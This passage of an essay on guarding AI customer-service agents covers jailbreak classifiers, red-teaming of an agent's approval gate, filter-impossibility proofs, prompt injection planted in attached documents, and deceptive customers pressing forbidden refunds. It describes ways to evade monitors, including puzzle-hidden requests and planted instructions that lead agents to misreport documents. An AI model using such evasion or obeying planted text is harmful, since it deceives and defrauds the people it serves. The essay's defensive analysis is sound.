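The savings are beyond doubt, but the gain in security is less certain. If the first and last designs were equally easy to break, chance alone would still split their 14 serious jailbreaks at least this favourably to the newer design about 15% of the time. Results also depend on who attacks. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the programme found several, with considerable effort and automated tools. A similar group might also find some for the fourth.

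The final design also illustrates the earlier point about models that fail together. On the red-teamers' attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other, and pairing the probe with a classifier worked better than pairing two classifiers. A shop usually can't copy this design because it rents its acting model over the internet and can't access the model's internal states.

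### Why a weapons recipe is easier to police than a refund

Developers can train a classifier to recognise instructions for making a nerve agent because the text is dangerous whoever asks for it. They can write down what is forbidden and produce thousands of examples. But "Refund $150, order 4417" can be the right or wrong decision depending on what was in the parcel. If the text is identical in both cases, no number of examples can teach a classifier to tell them apart.

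The weapon-maker also has to succeed many times. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by treating a weapon as a series of steps and giving the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each. If the attacker needs detailed answers for ten steps, the chance of getting them all is about 0.6%. A dishonest customer needs the shop to say yes only once, so a 60% chance would be disastrous for the shop.

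Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaking methods on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other, so an attacker might end up with instructions that don't work. The shop has no comparable protection, because a refund is worth the same amount even if the story used to get it was clumsy.

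Classifiers that cover more subjects raise more false alarms. Anthropic's improved 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points when they covered only chemical weapons, but refused about 1.74% of traffic when they also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured the two figures somewhat differently. A year later, better engineering had brought the refusal rate down to 0.05%, so much of the increase can be avoided.

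Cybersecurity is broader still, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards, which cover cybersecurity among other subjects, triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure includes correct interventions, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the later Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic claims its safeguards are equally robust.

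"A bad business decision" is a much broader category than any of these, and it means something different in every company. The shop can do better by splitting it into narrower questions and using ordinary code to answer the ones it can.

### Repairing auto mode

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode's gate in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions, then gave Anthropic a set that had got past the gate, with advice on how to stop them. Anthropic repaired the gate, mainly by giving it more facts about the system it was protecting. Apollo then tested the repaired gate on a second set of attacks, which Anthropic never saw.

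Anthropic reports that on that second set, the gate now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that the fix generalized beyond the examples Apollo supplied.

The 2% matters more than it seems to. If a gate misses a share *m* of attacks, and a round of repair has the effect that Anthropic describes, the new miss rate is

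*m*/2 + 0.02 × (1 − *m*)

With a starting rate of 12%, the formula gives 7.8%, close to the reported figure. If each further round worked equally well, the rate would fall to 5.7%, then 4.7%, and level off just under 4%, because each round would then open as many gaps as it closed. Real repairs won't follow the formula exactly, but a developer who checks only that old attacks now fail could miss the new gaps.

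Neither company reports a further round in which attackers studied the repaired gate, so the 7% shows how well the repair generalised but not how long the gate would withstand someone trying to beat it now. Anthropic also warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures. Neither company reports how the repair affected false alarms.

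Apollo Research plans to repeat such campaigns when developers release new versions of their checks or when more dangerous models appear. Apollo sells monitoring software and red-teaming, so it has a commercial interest in repeating them. Repeating them is still sound practice, because each new version can fail in new places.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

Two theoretical results seem to suggest that no check can work. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a censor that must judge a model's output by its meaning. Models can write programs, and Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a particular property. A censor that had to judge every possible output correctly would need such a procedure. Glukhov and colleagues add that a capable model can disguise a forbidden answer as a permitted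 one, and that a user can assemble something forbidden from permitted pieces.

The theorem shows that no censor can judge an unlimited range of outputs without ever being wrong. It doesn't limit the share of real attacks a classifier can catch, and it doesn't apply to a short list of actions. The shop's gate receives one of a few operations, with an amount and an order number, and a computer can always check whether 600 is more than 150. Auto mode's gate has a harder task because it must judge scripts whose effects may be hard to predict.

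The point about permitted pieces does apply to the shop, and it is another reason to limit a customer's total claims as well as each payment. Crosley makes a similar point about Rehberger's attack on auto mode, in which each step looked reasonable on its own.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have less computing power than the model they guard, as most affordable ones do. It proves that for some models, an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones. In effect, the attacker hides the request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The paper also identifies a setting in which filtering the model's answers is just as hard.

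Both results rely on cryptographic assumptions about how hard certain puzzles are. The first shows only that vulnerable models can exist, not how easily anyone could exploit a particular product this way. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. The probe in Anthropic's newer classifier partly avoids this objection because it uses the guarded model's own computation.

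A disguise of this kind can get a message past a warden, but it doesn't hide the resulting refund from the gate. Whatever the message contains, the acting model has to write a refund line that the payment software accepts, and the gate compares that same line with the order record, which takes almost no computing power. The gate can still approve a refund based on a false claim that an item arrived broken, because it lacks the facts to check the claim, and more computing power wouldn't supply them.

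### Official judgements and the attacker's costs

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that because prompt injection may never be completely fixed, a business that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have picked the wrong job for a language model. He also warned buyers to beware of any product whose makers claim it can "stop" such attacks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made a similar admission that month about whether prompt injection can be fixed. Anthropic accepts that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

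All of them still build or recommend defences, partly for economic reasons. Suppose a dishonest customer stands to gain $450, each attempt takes five minutes, and 1% of attempts succeed. The customer needs 100 attempts on average, or a little over eight hours, and earns about $54 an hour. If a second model cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the same fraud takes about 83 hours and pays $5.40 an hour, and most people would give up. Software that writes and sends the messages would reduce the time a fraudster spends on each attempt, so this protection is weaker against an organised fraudster than against an opportunist.

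The shop can also limit the number of attempts. If it refers a customer to staff after five refused claims, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives the customer about a 5% chance overall, compared with 63% over 100 attempts. A determined customer can open new accounts, but that takes time and leaves traces. David C recommends logging what an agent reads and does because attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed actions can reveal them before they succeed.

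Fooling the check takes much less effort after the first success. A customer who finds a story that works can reuse it the next day or post it online, and the next person needs only one attempt. Until the shop notices the pattern and repairs the check, only the limit on total refunds restricts its losses.

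## Whether a second model can settle conflicting instructions and goals

Even with no fraudster involved, the shop's agent could send a customer both a replacement and a refund, because it had instructions both to please customers and to protect the margin. A second model can help with such a conflict only if somebody has decided which instruction takes priority, and in the shop nobody has decided this for every case.

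| Conflict | Example in the shop | Which side should win |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's instruction against the owner's | A repair report attached to a claim contains an instruction to refund $600 | The owner's, because a document has no authority over the agent |
| A customer's wish against the owner's policy | A customer demands $600 for a $150 item | The policy, because the shop ranks above its customers |
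| Two of the owner's own goals | An honest customer wants money for a broken item, but a replacement is cheaper | Nobody has said |

### Ranking instructions by their source

Developers train chat models to follow instructions but to refuse dangerous ones. *Jailbroken* (2023) calls these goals "competing objectives" and traces some jailbreaks to messages that put the two in conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposes training models to rank instructions by their source, much as an operating system gives programs different levels of privilege.

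This ranking can settle the conflicts between the shop's instructions and the repair report or the customer's demand. It can't settle a conflict between the shop's two goals, because both arrive in the same set of instructions and so have the same rank. Adding levels wouldn't change that. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), published training methods stop at three or four levels. The paper adds a fifth, but all five still rank sources of text.

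### How reliably models follow the ranking

In early tests, models handled conflicting instructions poorly. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, gave six models pairs of instructions that no answer could satisfy together, such as a developer's demand for at least ten sentences and a user's demand for fewer than five. When given a single instruction, the models followed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When two conflicted, they obeyed the higher-ranked one in only 9.6% to 45.8% of responses, depending on the model. They rarely mentioned the conflict, and none did so in more than about a fifth of its responses. The conflicts were about length, language and wording, so the models may have had little reason to treat the developer's preference as important.

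Newer models do much better, though not all of them. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models followed the developer's instruction over a user's 84.6% of the time, and the user's instruction over text from a tool 69.6% of the time.

| Model | Developer's instruction kept against a user | User's instruction kept against tool text |
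|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

If a shop used Claude Opus 4.6, its customers would pose a greater risk than their repair reports, so a second model that only looked for planted instructions would add little. If the shop used Grok 4.20, the reports would pose the greater risk, and the second model would be more useful.

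The wording of the rule also mattered. On a set of conflicts with users, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the developer's message reinforced its rule, partly by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it.

Planted text changed what the models wrote more often than the actions they took. They resisted 94.0% of planted instructions to close other people's support tickets, but only 45.4% of those to misreport what a document contained. A check on payments wouldn't catch planted text in a repair report that leads the agent to give the manager false information.

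McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, an AI security company. Each of their tests contains only one message from the user, so they did not test the harder case of a customer who argues for an hour.

### Customers who press against a written policy

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) and the tests that followed it evaluate agents in longer conversations. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who talks to an airline's or a shop's agent. As in TACT-Bench, the agent has a written policy, and software checks the final state of the database.

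Because an agent can get a task right once and wrong the next time, Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that *k* runs of the same task all succeed. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, it is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

averaged over the tasks, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With four runs per task, pass^4 is simply the share of tasks on which all four succeed. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each run would score only 66%. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks in a single run, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%.

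Most of these simulated customers aren't trying to outwit the agent. Nakash and colleagues compared ordinary simulated customers with ones who had studied the policy and planned a deception, using 20 airline requests that the policy forbids. The ordinary customers got GPT-4o to take the forbidden action in 42.5% of runs, and the planners succeeded in 70.0%. In 2026, another group tried the planned deception on an unguarded GPT 5.4 agent with the same 20 requests, and it succeeded in 20.0% of runs.

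Agents are also far from reliable on other recent tests. *τ-knowledge*, from Sierra, which also made τ-bench, spreads a bank's rules over 698 documents. The best model at its launch in March 2026 passed 25.5% of tasks in a single run and 9.3% in all four runs. GPT-5.5 has since reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Finding the rules is only part of the difficulty, because at launch no model passed more than about 40% even when Sierra gave it the relevant documents. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) simulates emotional customers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in all three runs on 32.2% of its tasks across ten kinds of business and 44.3% in retail. Those scores reflect the difficulty of the tasks as well as the customers' emotions.

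*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers behave differently from human ones. It also notes that audits found faulty tasks in the original τ-bench, to which Sierra has since added corrections. A wrong final database also doesn't show why an agent failed, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separately checks for refunds above the price paid and for exceptions the agent makes after an emotional appeal or an unverified claim of authority.

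### What a policy checker adds

A second model can check an agent against a written policy because the policy already determines which instruction or goal takes priority. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) introduces a gate that reads the whole conversation before each change to the database. The gate compares the change with the policy and a checklist, then either allows it or tells the agent what is missing.

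In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) describe their later system, which turns the policy into a map of required steps. After each customer message, a second model determines how far each open request has progressed and gives the agent its next step, while ordinary code saves the progress. The system blocks the first unapproved change after each message, but an immediate second attempt can get through, so the system is more advisory than binding.

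The table gives pass^4. In every case the checker ran on the same model as the agent.

| Business and acting model | No checker | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT 5.4 | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Airline, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.0% | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| Retail, GPT 5.4 | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom, GPT 5.4 | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

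Both systems helped in the airline tests, PolicyGuard mainly by improving refusals. In all four runs, all three models using PolicyGuard correctly handled all 24 tasks that required a refusal. But the share of permitted changes that GPT 5.4 completed in every run stayed at 19.2%. PolicyGuide's largest gain came in telecom, where agents have to diagnose faults in a fixed order.

The retail gains were not statistically significant, but only 7 of the 114 retail tasks require a refusal, so they are weak evidence about customers who press for forbidden refunds. On the 20 forbidden airline requests, planned deception succeeded in 20.0% of runs without a checker (16 of 80), 12.5% with PolicyGuard (10 of 80) and 8.7% with PolicyGuide (7 of 80). With counts this small, the difference between the two checkers could easily be chance.

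The benefits may also be smaller for a better agent. Sierra reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks in a single run. The unguarded GPT 5.4 agent in these experiments passed 64.0% in airline and 38.4% in telecom, which left the checkers more failures to correct.

When the agent reviewed its own proposed change with the same policy and checklist, its airline score rose from 46% to 50%, compared with 58% when the separate checker did the review. This supports giving the review to a second model, even a copy of the first.

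PolicyGuard also complicates the case for hiding the conversation from a gate. The airline's policy requires the customer's explicit consent before a booking, but the booking command looks the same with or without it. A gate that sees only the command must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one. When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from a version of the checker, it let through none of the permitted changes in 104 runs. But a gate that reads the conversation can be misled by false claims in it. When customers falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, PolicyGuard's agent got 21 of 24 refusal tasks right in every run, down from all 24, compared with 18 for the unguarded agent. A shop could avoid most of this trade-off by having customers confirm with a button and sending the gate only the result.

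### When the owner's own goals conflict

Suppose an honest customer's $150 item arrives broken and she prefers a refund to a replacement. The refund costs the shop $150, while a replacement costs it the wholesale price, say $90. The refund is better for the shop only if pleasing her is worth more than $60. The shop's records contain both costs, but not the value of pleasing a customer, because the owner never decided what that was.

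A test of such a conflict has no correct answer to score against. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a related problem, in which an agent's stored notes about a user contradict a standing procedure and nobody has ranked one above the other. It contrasts this with τ-bench, where the policy always takes precedence. It measures only which source an agent tends to favour.

A second model can calculate the $60 difference but can't determine whether the owner would pay it. If it has only the agent's instructions, it must guess too. If the shop gives it a separate goal, such as a margin target, it will apply that goal whether or not the owner meant it to come first. The shop may then lose the money in another way, as when Claudius's chief executive cut discounts but tripled refunds.

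The two models may also guess differently about what the owner wants. Suppose the acting model chooses as if pleasing a customer were worth $80, and the gate as if it were worth $40. The agent tells the customer that a refund is coming, the gate blocks the refund, and the agent ships a replacement. The shop has broken a promise because its two models had different priorities. If both had made the same guess, their agreement would still not be evidence of what the owner wanted.

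A second model may be able to learn the owner's priority from the manager's past decisions. If she has refunded every customer in this position, the inference is reasonable, but the model is only applying a priority she set. The inference is riskier in a new kind of case. Auto mode's gate made a similar mistake when it took a loose remark for consent.

Even an arbitrary choice can prevent contradictions if the shop always makes the same one. For example, a rule that every broken item gets a replacement would prevent the double payment even if the owner would have preferred refunds. But code can apply such a rule without a second model, and the shop might as well ask the owner which rule she wants.

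### A stated order of goals

The owner could settle most of these conflicts in advance with a short list:

1. Never give back more than the price paid, counting a replacement as a full refund.
2. Keep any commitment on record.
3. Give the customer the remedy she prefers if it costs at most $60 more than the cheapest one.
4. Otherwise, choose the cheapest remedy.

The $60 matters as much as the order of the list. If the list put the margin above pleasing customers, the agent would have to disappoint a customer to save one cent. Because the price limit comes first, the agent has to send even a genuine promise of $600 to the manager.

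Software can apply such a priority order directly. When several approval policies cover the same action, the system described in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies the one with the highest priority, and it holds sensitive actions until someone approves them. A second model could apply the parts of an order that need judgement, such as whether a message states a preference for money. The nearest evidence that a stated order would help comes from McCauley and colleagues, who found that firmer wording improved compliance, but their rules ranked the developer above the user and did not rank the developer's own goals.

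### A record of commitments

Ranking goals prevents contradictions only if the gate has a record of what the shop has already done. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that actions can each pass a check but together break a policy, as several small refunds can.

Timing can cause the same failure. In one of their examples, an insurer must refer any customer with past losses above $250,000 to a manager. A customer with losses of $210,000 passes the check, a later document adds $75,000, and the check isn't run again. The shop's gate should therefore compare an action with the record at the moment of payment, even if it approved the same action earlier.

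The shop's record could list what the shop has promised, booked, paid and cancelled on each order. The payment and shipping software would write the entries, so neither the customer nor the agent could change them. The disputed order would then go as follows.

| The agent proposes | The gate's decision | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A replacement | Allow | Replacement booked |
| A $600 refund | Refuse, because it exceeds the price and a replacement is booked | Replacement booked |
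| A $150 refund | Refuse until the agent cancels the replacement | Replacement booked |
| Cancelling the replacement, which hasn't shipped | Allow | Nothing outstanding |
| A $150 refund | Allow | Refunded in full |

Every decision in the table is a simple comparison that code can make. A second model is more useful for checking promises, which the agent can make without using any tool and which PolicyGuard doesn't check. The shop could require its agent to enter each promise in the record before making it, and have a second model check outgoing messages for promises missing from the record. The second model would have to judge whether a phrase like "we'll make this right" commits the shop to anything, and Kurady and colleagues warn that two language models with similar training may misjudge it in the same way.

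They also advise working from the original entries, because a series of accurate summaries can lose an important condition. "Replacement if the customer sends a photo" might become "replacement offered", and the gate would then enforce a promise the shop never made. A record also fails if one customer uses several accounts that the shop can't connect. These are arguments and invented examples rather than test results, and most of the paper's authors work at a start-up.

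PolicyGuide offers some experimental support for keeping a structured record. On 40 telecom tasks, pass^4 was 25.0% without a checker, 35.0% when the checker kept notes on each request but had no map of the steps, and 67.5% when it also recorded each request's place on the map. The shop should probably record commitments in fixed fields too, rather than in a model's free-form notes.

### When the order is silent

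No list of rules covers every case. If a customer asks for a refund after the replacement has left the warehouse, the shop's four rules don't specify whether she must return the replacement before getting the refund. The agent should ask the manager, and the shop should add the manager's answer to the list so that the next customer doesn't have to wait.

It is hard to recognise when the list doesn't cover a conflict. The models that Geng and colleagues tested usually picked an instruction without mentioning the conflict. Code can refer any action that matches none of the rules, but it won't detect a conflict that nobody anticipated. A second model could report which goals each option would serve and whether the list ranks them, without deciding which goal takes priority, but its reports would still need testing. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build customer-service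 agents from a client's documents, doesn't measure the ability to recognise such conflicts. Its designers removed contradictions from the documents so that they could score the results, and they left disagreement among the client's staff to future work.

### Contradictions over weeks

A high pass^k score doesn't show that an agent will keep to its commitments, because each run starts again from the same database. The score measures how consistently the agent handles the same request when it is repeated, so an agent could score well and still forget on Friday what it promised on Monday. PolicyGuide tracks several requests, but only within one conversation, and *τ^τ-Bench* stops when the new agent is ready for use. Project Vend ran for long periods, but without a comparison group.

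Researchers could test this directly by running the same simulated shop for a month, with returning customers, policy changes and more than one agent working on the same orders. They could compare a version with no record, one whose code checks a record, and one that adds a second model, counting the actions in each that conflict with an earlier one. A real shop can roughly count its own conflicts by searching past orders for any that received both a refund and a replacement.
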